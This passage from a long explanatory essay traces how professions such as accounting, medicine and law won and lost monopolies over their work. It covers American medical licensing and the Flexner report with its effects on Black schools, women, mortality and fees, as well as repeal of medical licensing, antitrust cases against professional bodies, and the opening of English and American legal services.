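Accountants had also sought legal protection for their work. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to give their tax work papers the protection it gave lawyers', but Congress later gave accountants' clients a limited privilege of confidentiality. Accountants had more to gain from joint firms in which lawyers could share fees with them, which the American Bar Association's model rules forbade. In July 2000 a commission of the association recommended lifting the ban, but its House of Delegates rejected the proposal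 the same month. The states continued the debate, and by June 2001 committees in 12 jurisdictions had approved the idea.

Then the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also ruined its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and more scandals followed in 2002. By April 2003 only seven jurisdictions were still moving toward approval, and 25 states had rejected it. Congress also restricted what else accountants could sell to companies they audited. Nnona describes the lawyers before Enron as despondent and close to giving in. They held out largely because their opponents had discredited themselves. The respite did not last everywhere. Faulconbridge and colleagues report that by 2021 the four remaining giant accounting firms had well-developed legal services in England.

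The success of accountants fits badly with the theory that abstract knowledge decides contests between professions. Accountants had no distinctive theory of their own and drew on law, bookkeeping, statistics and economics. Their main claim was that nobody else combined these fields, which Nnona finds intellectually unconvincing. Yet they expanded faster than lawyers for most of the century, and a modest theory and a buyer who favored them seem to have been enough.

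### Employers, governments and clients

The theory is better at predicting where a contest will start than who will win it. The 2019 review attributes this to the theory's complexity, since the theory includes many factors and, like Larson's list of resources, provides no way to weight them.

Which profession wins often depends on people or organizations outside both. Chief financial officers and Congress did much to settle the dispute over tax. Bellini and Maestripieri report in *Introduction. Within, between, beyond* that sociologists now treat employing organizations as a "fifth actor" in the regulation of professions, alongside practitioners, clients, states and universities. *The Professions Are Dead, Long Live the Professions* gives the example of American doctors, who became part of a system of institutional and corporate medicine in less than a decade. Competition from other professions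 does not obviously explain such a fast change.

A profession can also lose work because its clients leave. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' body, complained that the merchants of the City of London had practically abandoned the High Court. Tired of its delays and costs, they took their disputes to arbitrators of their own choosing, and the lawyers lost the work with little resistance. According to Habinek (2019), other occupations, as well as clients and governments, must accept a profession's claim to a kind of work.

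Abbott had seen some of this before he published his book. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* used complaints about unqualified practice, in England between 1870 and 1940 and in two American states between 1910 and 1950, to find out who was taking lawyers' work. The chief competitors were corporations in America and the state in Britain. Neither is a profession, so a theory of competition between professions needed a way to include them.

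His later answer was the idea of linked ecologies. An ecology is a set of actors competing for positions, and the professions, politics and the universities are all ecologies. Some issues, which he calls hinges, matter in two ecologies at once. A bill to license doctors may help them against other healers and also help legislators with no particular interest in medicine against their opponents. He also describes avatars, which are attempts to copy an actor from one ecology into another. His examples of avatars linking professions and universities include computer science and criminal justice. *Trans-local professional projects* (Blok, Lindstrøm and colleagues, 2018) applies linked ecologies to professional projects that reach beyond one locality.

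This is a good reply to the charge that he ignored the state, because it no longer treats the state as a neutral referee. It also suggests that the state might withdraw its backing from a profession when the political bargain behind that backing stops being useful to politicians. But it doesn't make outcomes easier to predict, since forecasting one contest now requires following at least two.

### Expertise that grows when experts share it

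Larson and Abbott mostly assume that experts gain by keeping work for themselves. The sociologist Gil Eyal challenged this assumption by asking why diagnoses of autism had risen so much. Doctors rarely diagnosed autism in the era of large institutions, when they labeled many disabled children "mentally retarded" and separated them from their families. From the 1970s, care moved to local services, where parents met therapists regularly and began to take part in diagnosis and treatment. The Society Pages' *Learning to See the Spectrum* summarizes Eyal's conclusion that diagnoses rose because relationships among parents, therapists, researchers and activists had changed and doctors had started to take parents' observations more seriously, not because experts had acquired new knowledge or skills.

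Eyal therefore separates experts from expertise. Experts are the people whom others recognize as competent to do a task. Expertise is the whole network that gets the task done, including instruments, checklists, clinics and lay people as well as professionals. A mother who records her son's behavior for a therapist is part of this network, even without a license. Childhood schizophrenia, by contrast, was treated in clinics without the parents, and the diagnosis became less common. So the reach of expertise and the power of experts can move in opposite directions, and a profession that guards its work closely may end up with less influence than one that gives some of it away.

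The autism case has limits as evidence. The Society Pages notes that diagnostic criteria and public awareness changed over the same years, so the new relationships explain only part of the rise in diagnoses. The rise also doesn't show that diagnoses became more accurate. Parents were unusually useful partners because they lived with the child and saw things that no clinician could see in an hour's appointment. Outsiders who cannot observe the problem have less to offer, so experts have less reason to let them in.

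## How did American medicine close its ranks, and did patients gain?

In 1860 anyone in the United States could practice medicine and use the title "Dr." The market was crowded, and most doctors had learned as apprentices, according to *Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from the historian James Mohr's book on medical licensing. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of physicians were Regulars, who followed the teaching of the oldest medical schools and had traditionally bled and purged their patients. Their main rivals were Homeopaths, who gave tiny doses of substances that would cause symptoms like the patient's in a healthy person, and Eclectics, who favored herbs. Many patients found the rivals' treatments easier to bear.

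By the 1930s a new doctor generally needed a degree from a school that the American Medical Association (AMA), the Regulars' national body, had approved. Establishing this requirement took several measures over some fifty years, and only one of them gave the profession control over how many doctors the country trained.

### A license to practice

States began to experiment seriously with medical licensing in the 1870s, decades after many of them had repealed weaker early laws. Mohr considers West Virginia the first state to pass and enforce a really restrictive law. Under its 1882 statute, a doctor could qualify by showing a diploma from a "reputable medical college", proving ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or passing an examination before members of the State Board of Health. Anyone who practiced without the board's certificate risked a fine of $50 to $500,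 up to a year in jail, or both.

A doctor named Dent challenged this law. He had practiced in Newburg since 1876, too short a time to qualify under the ten-year rule. He had a diploma from an Eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the board members for his district sent it back because the college did not meet the board's definition of reputable. A jury found him guilty of practicing without a certificate, and the court fined him $50. His lawyer argued that the state had taken away a valuable practice and made its return depend on the consent of "an arbitrary board".

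Dent lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in January 1889 (*Dent v. West Virginia*). Justice Field agreed that the right to continue in a profession was often worth a great deal and a state could not take it away arbitrarily. But he held that a state could demand qualifications, however strict, if they were relevant to the work and attainable by reasonable study. Like the functionalist sociologists after him, he argued that few people can judge a physician, so the public has to rely on a license.

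The West Virginia statute called for a diploma from a reputable college in the applicant's own school of medicine, so it did not openly favor the Regulars over Homeopaths or Eclectics. But the board decided which colleges were reputable, and *Dent* left that power in place. Other states were now free to copy the law, and Mohr says decades of similar fights followed. In Wheeling, the quarrel over licensing ended a friendship between two former board members, George Baird and George Garrison, and in 1891 Garrison shot Baird dead in the street.

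### A list of acceptable schools

A law that accepts only reputable colleges requires someone to decide which colleges are reputable. Harvard Medical School's *The Flexner Report* dates the AMA's Council on Medical Education to 1904. The council inspected the country's schools and, according to *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*, approved only 82 of 160. The AMA began rating schools, and state boards used the ratings when they tightened their requirements.

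The council did not publish the results of its inspection. *Flexner's 1910 Report* (2022), an article in the physicians' magazine *Physician Outlook*, explains that an AMA attack on competing schools would have looked bad while the government was breaking up business trusts. The AMA instead asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to survey the schools. Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910) records that the foundation's trustees authorized the study in November 1908.

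Abraham Flexner had run a private school in Louisville and written a critical book about American colleges. He was not a physician, and the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report* says he had never been inside a medical school. He doubted his own qualifications, but the University of Kansas' *Educational and Institutional Reform* reports that Henry Pritchett, the foundation's president, did not want someone who would see the schools as a practitioner would. Flexner took Johns Hopkins as his model and spent about 18 months visiting all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. Many were small businesses that depended on student fees, with poor laboratories, few books and little contact with patients. He judged about two-thirds of the schools hopeless.

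Flexner wanted to cut the number of medical schools to 31. According to *Quality of life returns from basic research*, this would have left 20 states without one, but legislatures made sure that nearly every state kept at least one.

The surviving schools needed money, because laboratories and full-time professors cost far more than rented lecture rooms. National History Day's *Immediate Reform*, a student history project, notes that Carnegie made no financial commitment to Flexner's recommendations. The General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity where Flexner later had a position, took up the work. Private donors helped too. At Washington University in St. Louis, which Flexner had harshly criticized, the benefactor Brookings worked with him to provide an endowment, laboratories, teaching hospitals and a full-time faculty. Washington University School of Medicine's *Information for Our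 Community* says that one of the first department heads Brookings recruited later won a Nobel Prize.

### Which step controlled the numbers?

The number of medical schools was already falling when Flexner began his survey. The school counts below come from E. Richard Brown's history *Rockefeller Medicine Men* (1979), as quoted in National History Day's *Public Reaction*. The graduate counts are the AMA's, rounded to the nearest hundred.

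| Year | Medical schools | Graduates that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 166 | 5,700 |
| 1910 | 133 | 4,400 |
| 1915 | 104 | 3,500 |
| 1929 | 76 | 4,400 |

The country lost 33 medical schools between 1904 and 1910, more than half of the total lost by 1915 and more than a third of the total lost by 1929. The number of graduates also fell faster in the six years before Flexner's report than in the five years after it. His visits may have hastened a few closures, but his published findings cannot explain closures that happened before the report came out.

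A school's survival depended more on its AMA rating than on Flexner's findings, because state boards acted on the rating. The AMA gave its top rating to 38 white schools that Flexner had recommended for closure. In 1912 the boards formed a national federation, which accepted the AMA's ratings as authoritative, and in many states graduates of a poorly rated school could not get a license.

Requiring doctors to graduate from approved schools gave the profession control over their numbers. A licensing exam alone doesn't limit the number of doctors, because new schools can open and prepare more candidates to pass it. But if a board accepts only graduates of approved schools, the number of places at those schools limits the number of new doctors, and the body that approves the schools can press them to admit fewer students. Friedman recounts in *Capitalism and Freedom* that during the Depression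 the AMA's council wrote to the medical schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had reduced its intake. Some might have done so anyway in hard times, but it is unlikely that all of them would have done so at once without the letter.

Even with entry controlled, the number of new doctors did not keep falling. The 76 medical schools of 1929 produced about as many as the 133 of 1910, but the population had grown by about a third, so there were fewer new doctors per American.

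### The Black medical schools

Seven medical schools for Black students were open when Flexner made his survey, and only Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville survived. Knoxville Medical College closed in 1910, Flint in New Orleans in 1911 and Louisville National in 1912. Leonard, in North Carolina, lasted until about 1918 and the University of West Tennessee until 1923. Few Black students could go elsewhere, because most white schools refused them. Black doctors also had little say in the AMA. Harriet Washington recounts in *Apology Shines Light on Racial Schism in Medicine* that the AMA refused to seat three Black delegates at its meetings of 1870 and 1872, and that Black physicians founded their own National Medical Association in 1895.

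Of the Black medical schools, Flexner recommended keeping only Howard and Meharry, and people still argue about what he wrote. In 2020 the Association of American Medical Colleges removed his name from its most prestigious award, citing racist and sexist passages in the report. Physician Outlook defends him by restoring the context. Flexner wrote that "a well-taught negro sanitarian will be immensely useful" and that an untrained Black doctor with a degree was dangerous. A sanitarian was then a physician who specialized in public health, and Flexner was just as harsh about untrained doctors in general. He also wrote that Black people passed hookworm and tuberculosis to their white neighbors, but his critics usually leave out the end of the sentence, "precisely as the ignorant and unfortunate white contaminates him".

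The defense leaves out lines by Flexner that are harder to defend. Washington University School of Medicine's *1910* quotes his statement that "the negro must be educated not only for his sake but for ours", which shows he was writing for white readers. He expected Black physicians to treat only Black patients, wanted their training to stress hygiene over surgery, and hoped they would "serve their people humbly". He did not claim in these passages that Black students were less able, and he also wrote that a Black person had "his rights and due and value as an individual". But he took segregation for granted and planned a narrower role for Black doctors than for white ones.

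Flexner's report probably did not close the five Black schools by itself. Miller and Weiss (2012) conclude in *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* that the AMA and the state boards mattered more. They argue that the idea of a limited role for Black doctors came partly from the Black schools themselves, and find that Flexner was more lenient toward Howard and Meharry than toward comparable white schools. He spent much of the next 30 years raising money for the two schools, and pressed the AMA to give Meharry the top rating its graduates needed for a license.

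Of the new standards, the requirement that medical students have four years of high school did particular damage. It applied to students of every race, but it excluded most Black southerners, because in parts of the South as few as 3 percent of Black children had access to a high school. Enrollment at three of the five schools fell steeply from 1906, before Flexner had visited any of them.

Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020) estimated the long-term loss in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*. They assumed that each closed school would have started from its historical average, which ranged from about 3 graduates a year at Knoxville to 11 at Leonard, and grown steadily until it reached 100 a year. In one version, each school's annual number of graduates rose by 0.9 a year, the rate at Howard and Meharry between 1930 and 2019. In the other, it rose by 1.3 a year,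 the rate at the newer Morehouse School of Medicine after 1985. Under these assumptions, the five schools would have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019. If only Leonard and West Tennessee had survived, the figure would be between 10,587 and 13,403. They also estimated that the five schools would have added 355 Black graduates in 2019 alone, a 29 percent increase.

Nearly all of this loss comes from assuming that the schools would have grown. If the five schools had stayed at their historical size until 2019, the same arithmetic would give only about 3,100 graduates. The slower growth rate also looks too high, because the study applied 0.9 a year, the combined increase for Howard and Meharry, to each closed school separately. Halving it brings the five-school total to about 15,000. Physician Outlook also objects that the projection ignores the Depression and later competition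 from desegregated schools. Campbell and colleagues call the consequences of keeping the schools open "a matter of conjecture", and the figure of 35,315 is best read as an upper limit.

The loss was real, although nobody can estimate its size well. Bowdoin College's *Racial Bias in the Flexner Report* states that Black Americans made up 2.5 percent of physicians in 1910 and 2.2 percent in 2008. From 1910 to 1930, there was one Black doctor for every 3,000 Black Americans.

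### Women and poorer students

*Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) found that women made up more than 10 percent of physicians in some cities by 1900, but that their share nationally fell after that. Historians often blame the reform of medical education. Flexner himself reported that the number of female medical students had dropped from 1,129 in 1904 to 921 in 1909, and he seemed puzzled. By the AMA's figures, the total number of medical students fell by roughly a fifth over the same years, so at that stage the number of women was falling at about the same rate as the number of men.

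Two of the three remaining women's colleges closed after the report. Flexner had advised donors to fund coeducational schools, which already taught 80 percent of female students, and he wanted hospitals to offer women internships on the same terms as men. But coeducational schools were closing too, and men were competing for the places that remained. Some states also restricted women's internships. The effects of higher standards are hard to separate from those of discrimination, because a school with more applicants than places can reject women and still fill its classes.

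Poor students faced a similar problem. Cheap night schools had let people study while working, but a school that taught at night could lose its chance of a top rating. A history of the profession quoted in *Quality of life returns from basic research* says that high costs and stricter requirements kept out working-class students, and that schools deliberately discriminated against Jews, women and Black applicants.

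### Did patients live longer?

Closing medical schools could have harmed patients by leaving them with fewer doctors, or helped them by leaving them with better ones. The best evidence comes from *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of every county in the United States from 1900 to 1930. It scores how heavily the closures affected each county, based on how far away the closing schools were, how many graduates they had produced and when they closed. This measure works because new doctors tended to settle near their medical school. According to an earlier version of the study, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), about 90 percent of graduates settled within 200 miles.

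Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of physicians per person by 4 percent. The fall would have been larger if doctors had not moved into the affected counties and older ones had not put off retirement. Yet the closures also reduced infant mortality by 8 percent and mortality among everyone else by 4 percent. Clay and colleagues suggest that the missing doctors had been so poorly trained that patients were better off without them.

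The closures changed the mix of doctors more than the total, which may explain how infant deaths could fall by 8 percent when the number of doctors fell by only 4 percent. In the 2023 version, which counted closures within 200 miles, the number of physicians in the average county fell by 2.3 percent and the number of young physicians by 5.5 percent. The decline among young physicians reached 10 percent by 1930. If recent graduates of the worst schools were the most dangerous doctors, removing some of them could have saved many lives.

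The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The 2023 version estimated that infant mortality fell by 4.2 percent, about half the later figure. It also found that practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses, became more common where schools had closed, and they may have given some of the care that doctors used to give. Cities were cleaning up their water and milk in the same years. The comparison allows for nationwide improvements and lasting differences between counties, but if counties near failing schools cleaned up faster, the estimated benefit of the closures would include the effect of cleaner water and milk. A county average could also hide losses among Black patients, who often had few other doctors to turn to.

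### What did patients pay?

The classic study of doctors' incomes, Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets's *Income from Independent Professional Practice* (1945), compared physicians with dentists around the early 1930s, because the two occupations attract similar people and need similar training. Physicians earned about a third more. Friedman and Kuznets estimated that physicians' longer training could justify roughly half of the difference, and attributed most of the rest to the difficulty of getting into medicine. A director of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the book, added a comment dissenting from this finding.

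The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Dentists also needed a license, so comparing doctors with them misses whatever licensing had added to the incomes of both occupations. But if medicine attracted abler or harder-working people, some of the difference in income was a return on ability or effort.

In *Price Discrimination in Medicine* (1958), Reuben Kessel, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that doctors were acting as a monopolist would when they charged rich patients more than poor ones for the same operation, a common practice that doctors described as charity. In a competitive market, the high fees would not last, because some surgeon would offer the rich patient a lower price. Kessel argued that the AMA's control over training kept surgeons from undercutting one another. Hospitals wanted interns and needed the AMA's approval to have them, so they had reason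 to follow its wishes about which doctors could use their facilities. A doctor who cut prices could lose his membership in the local medical society and then his access to a hospital.

Kessel pointed out that organized medicine opposed prepaid plans that charged rich and poor members the same, but accepted insurance that left doctors free to charge the rich more. Charity alone does not explain that difference. Still, whatever the doctors' motives, a sliding scale helps poor patients who could not have paid the ordinary fee, so his argument is better evidence of market power than of harm to every patient.

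### How the benefits and the monopoly came from one rule

The evidence on deaths and incomes is compatible. Both reflect the rule that a new doctor must come from an approved school, but they mostly describe different periods. The mortality study ends in 1930, by which time the worst schools had gone. The studies of incomes and prices describe the years after that, when the rule had fewer bad schools left to remove but the AMA still influenced admissions.

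Friedman would have preferred to publish the ratings and let patients choose. Andrews (2022), in *Reporting versus Reputation*, tested this approach using Flexner's published evaluations and found that doctors' established reputations were one of the main obstacles to its success. A patient who trusts the local doctor is unlikely to leave because of a report on the doctor's old school. Publishing the ratings alone would therefore probably have protected patients more slowly than closing the schools did.

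A standard can be compulsory without the profession controlling it. Justice Field was right that few patients can judge a physician, but judging a medical school is easier. Flexner had no medical training, yet he could see whether a laboratory had equipment and whether students ever met a patient, though he relied on doctors' ideas of what a good school should look like. A state could have let a public body with inspectors like him decide which schools to approve, and some German states had examined medical graduates through official boards since the eighteenth century. American states instead used the AMA's ratings, which already existed and cost them nothing.

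## How have legislatures and courts broken professional monopolies?

Legislatures have occasionally ended a professional monopoly by letting anyone do the work. More often, a legislature or court has kept the restriction but admitted one more occupation, or has kept the license requirement but taken away the profession's power to make rules for its own market. These three approaches have had very different results, though people describe all of them as breaking a monopoly.

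### How London's apothecaries became doctors

Henry VIII's charter and an act of Parliament gave London's physicians their monopoly. The College of Physicians could seek a penalty of £5 a month from anyone who practiced medicine without its license in London or within seven miles of it. Apothecaries were allowed to prepare and sell medicines but not to advise patients. According to the UK Parliament website, many gave advice anyway because poorer Londoners could not afford a physician.

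The college sued an apothecary named William Rose over his treatment of John Seale, a butcher. The jury found that Rose had prepared several medicines at Seale's request and sold them as suitable for his illness, without consulting a physician or charging for advice. The Court of Queen's Bench ruled that this was practicing medicine. Rose appealed, and in March 1704 the House of Lords reversed the judgment. The order gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the lords cared most about the missing fee, the needs of the poor or the college's reach.

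The college kept its charter and license but could no longer stop apothecaries from treating patients. *The Apothecary as Progenitor* quotes a writer who in 1813 found "general practitioners" of this kind in almost every English and Welsh village.

Two years later, the Apothecaries' Act of 1815 gave the apothecaries a monopoly of their own and put apothecaries throughout England and Wales under the London Society of Apothecaries, a trading company. Holloway argues in *The Apothecaries' Act, 1815* that the act's real function was to keep apothecaries below physicians. The only duty it described was making up physicians' prescriptions. But judges gradually extended the act to anyone who diagnosed internal illnesses and treated them with medicine, which outside the largest towns meant nearly every doctor.

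Applicants for the society's license also had to have served a five-year apprenticeship, which kept out many doctors with Scottish degrees. In 1833 the doctors of Manchester complained to Parliament that a Scottish-trained practitioner with four years of study faced a £20 fine for making up a single pill, while a druggist with no medical education could prescribe freely. In Parkin's terms, the apothecaries had risen by usurpation and then practiced exclusion. The Lords had opened the physicians' work to only one more occupation, so the next group of outsiders had to win access for themselves.

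### Two countries that let anyone practice medicine

American states went much further. *Professionals and populists* (Habinek and Haveman, 2019) counts 16 states with medical licensing laws in 1825, about two-thirds of the total. Most of these laws let a state medical society grant licenses, but they were fairly weak. An unlicensed healer usually could not sue a patient over an unpaid bill, and some states added a fine of $5 to $25.

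The earliest organized opponents were the Thomsonians, followers of the self-taught healer Samuel Thomson. He thought regular physicians' medicines were poisons and treated people with plants such as lobelia and cayenne pepper. He patented his system and sold it through agents. According to American Heritage, his guide sold more than 100,000 copies between 1822 and 1839, even though some Thomsonians went to jail for unlicensed practice.

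In New York, about 30,000 supporters of the herbalists petitioned the legislature to repeal the laws against botanic medicine, according to a minority report by Haskell, a member of the Assembly committee that considered the request. Connecticut's legislature received similar petitions in 1836 about the rule on unpaid bills. It asked the state's medical society to respond, and the New Haven County Medical Society reported on the question the next year.

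Party politics also helped. Andrew Jackson's Democrats campaigned against monopolies and exclusive privileges, and licensed physicians were an easy target. Habinek and Haveman found that each additional 10 percentage points of the vote for populist presidential candidates made a state 37 percent more likely to repeal its licensing law in a given year. Each college run by a rival school of medicine multiplied the likelihood by nearly 19. The second estimate is very imprecise because there were only 12 repeals to study, and the effect became unclear in one version of the analysis. Their article *A free market for medical care* (LSE Business Review, 2019) explains that rival healers led the campaign in states such as New York and Pennsylvania, while populist politicians mattered more in the South and on the frontier.

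Some legislatures repealed their medical licensing laws, and others exempted the rival schools from them. A few licensing boards collapsed without repeal, as in Illinois in 1827, when the state could not find enough doctors to serve. By the eve of the Civil War, regular physicians controlled licensing only in New Jersey, North Carolina and the District of Columbia.

It is hard to say whether patients suffered. Regular physicians were still bleeding patients and dosing them with mercury, so the old licenses had not protected patients from dangerous treatment. Homeopaths had figures showing that fewer of their patients died, probably because their drugs were often little more than water.

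Revolutionary France abolished the medical profession's institutions as well as its privileges. Before 1789, medical faculties and surgeons' guilds had decided who could practice. Fabiani-Salmon (2025), in *1793 : l’année où la France n’avait plus de médecine*, describes how the revolutionaries dismantled this system. A law of March 1791 let anyone take up any trade or profession, and another that year abolished the guilds and banned professional associations. Laws of 1792 and 1793 closed the universities and medical faculties. Rival healers do not seem to have led these changes. The revolutionaries objected to privilege in general and to the Church's role in education, and their measures against both also affected medicine.

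During the French Revolution, anyone became free to practice medicine after buying a trade permit, which officials issued without checking what the buyer knew. But the city of Nantes revived its examining jury almost at once, on the grounds that an edict of 1707 still applied (Corroller and Cuny, *L'enseignement de la médecine à Nantes sous la Révolution*). According to Heller's *Officiers de Sante* (1978), several local administrations elsewhere set up unofficial examining boards to protect the public from charlatans. The University of Montpellier issued provisional licenses illegally, Paris and Strasbourg did the same, and in 1797 the government recognized the licenses.

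### Why licensing came back

In late 1794 the chemist Antoine-François de Fourcroy used the army's need for doctors to persuade France's National Convention to found three medical schools. In 1803 he drew up the law that restored licensing and created two grades of practitioner. Doctors studied for four years at a medical school and could work anywhere. An *officier de santé* could qualify by spending six years as a doctor's pupil, but could practice only in his own *département* and could not perform major operations unsupervised.

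The guilds did not get their old powers back. Napoleon, as First Consul, appointed the local boards that examined the *officiers de santé*, a lower grade of medical practitioner. But doctors disliked the cheaper competition and campaigned against it for most of the century. A congress in Paris in 1845 overwhelmingly supported abolishing the lower grade, and Parliament did so in 1892. By then France had about 2,200 *officiers* and 12,300 doctors. Heller thinks poorer patients must have benefited from the lower grade, although it had done little to improve care in the countryside.

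The restored monopoly was stronger in law than in practice. In a petition published in 1859 as *Quackery in France*, physicians complained to the emperor that illegal healers advertised openly in rural areas. The ban on unqualified practice still exists, and *Regulating Alternative Healing in France, And the Problem of ‘Non-Medicine’* gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison and a fine of €30,000.

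In the United States, medical licensing came back because the regular physicians' rivals, the homeopaths and Eclectics, began to support it. They had founded colleges, journals and societies much like those of the regular physicians, and now had these institutions to protect. After the Civil War the three groups lobbied together, and in nearly every state they won either a board for each group or a shared board with separate examinations. In 1903 the AMA dropped its ban on members consulting with irregular doctors, which had been in its code of ethics since 1847.

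Sandvick (2008), in *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915*, shows that the boards mostly left organized rivals alone and prosecuted people outside the alliance, including midwives, osteopaths, opticians, magnetic healers and Christian Scientists. The political coalition behind repeal had broken up over slavery in the 1850s, and *Dent* had made the new laws hard to challenge in court.

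Licensing may have returned because patients wanted some way to recognize a competent doctor and repeal had not given them one. This explanation fits France fairly well, since local officials brought back examinations without waiting for the law. It fits the United States less well, because Sandvick finds that public support for licensing was lukewarm at best. Organized practitioners there wanted the licenses back, and no equally organized group wanted to keep medicine open. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that a repeal is unlikely to last when the people who benefit from it can later gain more by joining the monopoly.

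### Antitrust law reaches the professions

A prosecutor or anyone with grounds to sue can bring an antitrust case without the legislative majority that a repeal needs. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, though for decades many people assumed that it did not apply to medicine or law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover restrictions imposed by a state. Antitrust law can therefore reach the extra rules that a profession adds, but it cannot strike down a licensing requirement that a legislature has enacted.

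The American Medical Association (AMA) lost the first major case. In 1937 federal employees in Washington founded Group Health Association, a cooperative whose members paid a regular fee and saw salaried doctors. The AMA and the local medical society threatened to discipline doctors who worked with it and pressed hospitals to exclude them. A jury convicted both organizations, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *AMA v. United States* (1943). It held that Group Health was a business protected by the Sherman Act and that the defendants' profession did not excuse them, but it did not decide whether practicing medicine was itself a trade. The fines came to only $4,000. Group Health survived, but many states later passed laws that favored prepaid plans run by doctors.

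The Court went further in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check the title. The county bar association had published a schedule of minimum fees, and none of the 19 lawyers who answered their inquiries would charge less. According to Clark's *Monopoly Power in Defense of the Status Quo* (2012), the schedule worked so well because lawyers who undercut it risked discipline from the State Bar and knew that the others did too. The Court held that this was illegal price fixing and that the practice of law had no general exemption from the Sherman Act. Virginia had not required the schedule, so the state's authority did not protect it. Minimum fee schedules soon disappeared, though clients still had to hire a licensed lawyer.

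Two years later, in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona*, lawyers challenging Arizona's ban on lawyers' advertising lost their antitrust claim because the state's supreme court had made the rule, but they won on free speech grounds. Clark notes that the American Bar Association (ABA) opposed this ruling and the later ones that extended it. The case shows that a profession can protect a rule from antitrust law by having the state adopt it, but can still lose the rule under another law.

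In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, challenged the American Medical Association's (AMA) code of ethics. The code restricted advertising and the terms on which doctors could work for hospitals and health plans. It also discouraged business partnerships with non-physicians, such as a psychiatrist's partnership with a clinical psychologist. The AMA argued that a partner without medical training might push for unsound treatment that the physician could not prevent, according to the American Antitrust Institute, a group that favors more competition. The FTC ruled against the AMA in 1979, and a federal appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1982, which left the order in force. The AMA could still act against deceptive advertising, but it could no longer treat ordinary competition as unethical.

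After the FTC's order, doctors could advertise and take salaried jobs more freely, but the order did not let anyone new practice medicine. The institute's claim that America's professional guilds, apart from the lawyers', are "largely a thing of the past" is therefore too strong.

*Wilk v. AMA* concerned chiropractors, a rival occupation that treats patients mainly by manipulating the spine. States already licensed chiropractors, but the AMA had called chiropractic an unscientific cult, set up a committee to eliminate it, and told members that working with chiropractors was unethical. Chester Wilk and several other chiropractors sued in 1976. In 1987 Judge Susan Getzendanner ruled that the AMA had organized an illegal boycott, and an appeals court affirmed her decision in 1990.

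The AMA had argued that it was protecting patients. Getzendanner accepted that its concern about scientific method was genuine, but held that it had not shown the concern was objectively reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a public education campaign would not have been enough. She did not rule that chiropractic worked. Her injunction barred the AMA from interfering with doctors who chose to work with chiropractors, but each doctor or hospital could still refuse. The decision gives experts a workable rule: an association that thinks a rival is dangerous can publish its evidence but may not organize its members to shut the rival out.

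Accreditation was harder to open. In 1995 the Justice Department sued the ABA over its approval of law schools, which many states used to decide who could take the bar examination. According to the complaint, which Clark quotes, about 90 percent of the members of the ABA section in charge were legal educators. They had required schools to pay salaries comparable to those at other approved schools, and had never approved a for-profit school. The ABA settled and gave up these rules, but it kept the power to approve schools. That power can matter more than the examination, as the history of American medicine shows.

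The Supreme Court limited licensing boards' exemption from antitrust law in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were dentists, elected by the state's dentists. When beauticians and mall kiosks began offering cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling the providers to stop. State law did not mention whitening. The board argued that it was exempt from the Sherman Act because it was a state agency. The Court rejected this argument six to three, holding that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

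Some states responded by having an official review their boards' decisions, and did not have to replace the practitioners on the boards. A legislature can still reserve teeth whitening for dentists if it says so clearly. We can infer by analogy that an AI standards board on which people from competing AI companies held most of the votes would not be exempt from American antitrust law just because a government had created it.

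### Opening legal services by design

Antitrust cases deal with one practice at a time, often decades after it began. Some governments have instead decided in advance who else should be allowed to do a profession's work.

Solicitors in England and Wales long had a near-monopoly on conveyancing, the work of preparing the documents that transfer ownership of a house. Consumer groups thought the service was overpriced, and in 1983 the Labour politician Austin Mitchell introduced a bill to open the work to others. The Conservative government took up the idea, and the Administration of Justice Act 1985 created a new occupation, the licensed conveyancer, with its own regulator.

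A 1989 study by Simon Domberger and Avrom Sherr found that solicitors' fees had fallen as the new competition approached and that clients had become more satisfied. So much of the effect came from the threat of entry. Licensed conveyancers remained a small occupation, but they did use their new right, probably because they had no other business to fall back on, unlike the solicitors who gained the right to argue in the higher courts.

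The Legal Services Act 2007 required professional bodies such as the Law Society to separate representing lawyers from regulating them, after a government-commissioned review by David Clementi had criticized them for doing both. The act put a Legal Services Board with a lay majority above the regulators and sent clients' complaints to an independent ombudsman. It also let people who were not lawyers own law firms, but it kept a short list of "reserved" work, including court advocacy and most conveyancing, for people with a license.

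Independent regulation and new owners had a disappointing effect on prices. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in legal services was still not working well for individuals and small businesses. Only 17 percent of providers published their prices online, so clients had trouble comparing them. Regulators then required firms to publish prices for common services.

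Most US states still forbid non-lawyers to own a share of a law firm. In August 2020 the supreme courts of Arizona and Utah, which regulate lawyers in those states, relaxed this rule. Arizona repealed it, began licensing firms with outside owners, and created a license for legal paraprofessionals, who can handle some cases without a lawyer. Utah set up a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies could offer services that the ordinary rules prohibited and had to report the results.

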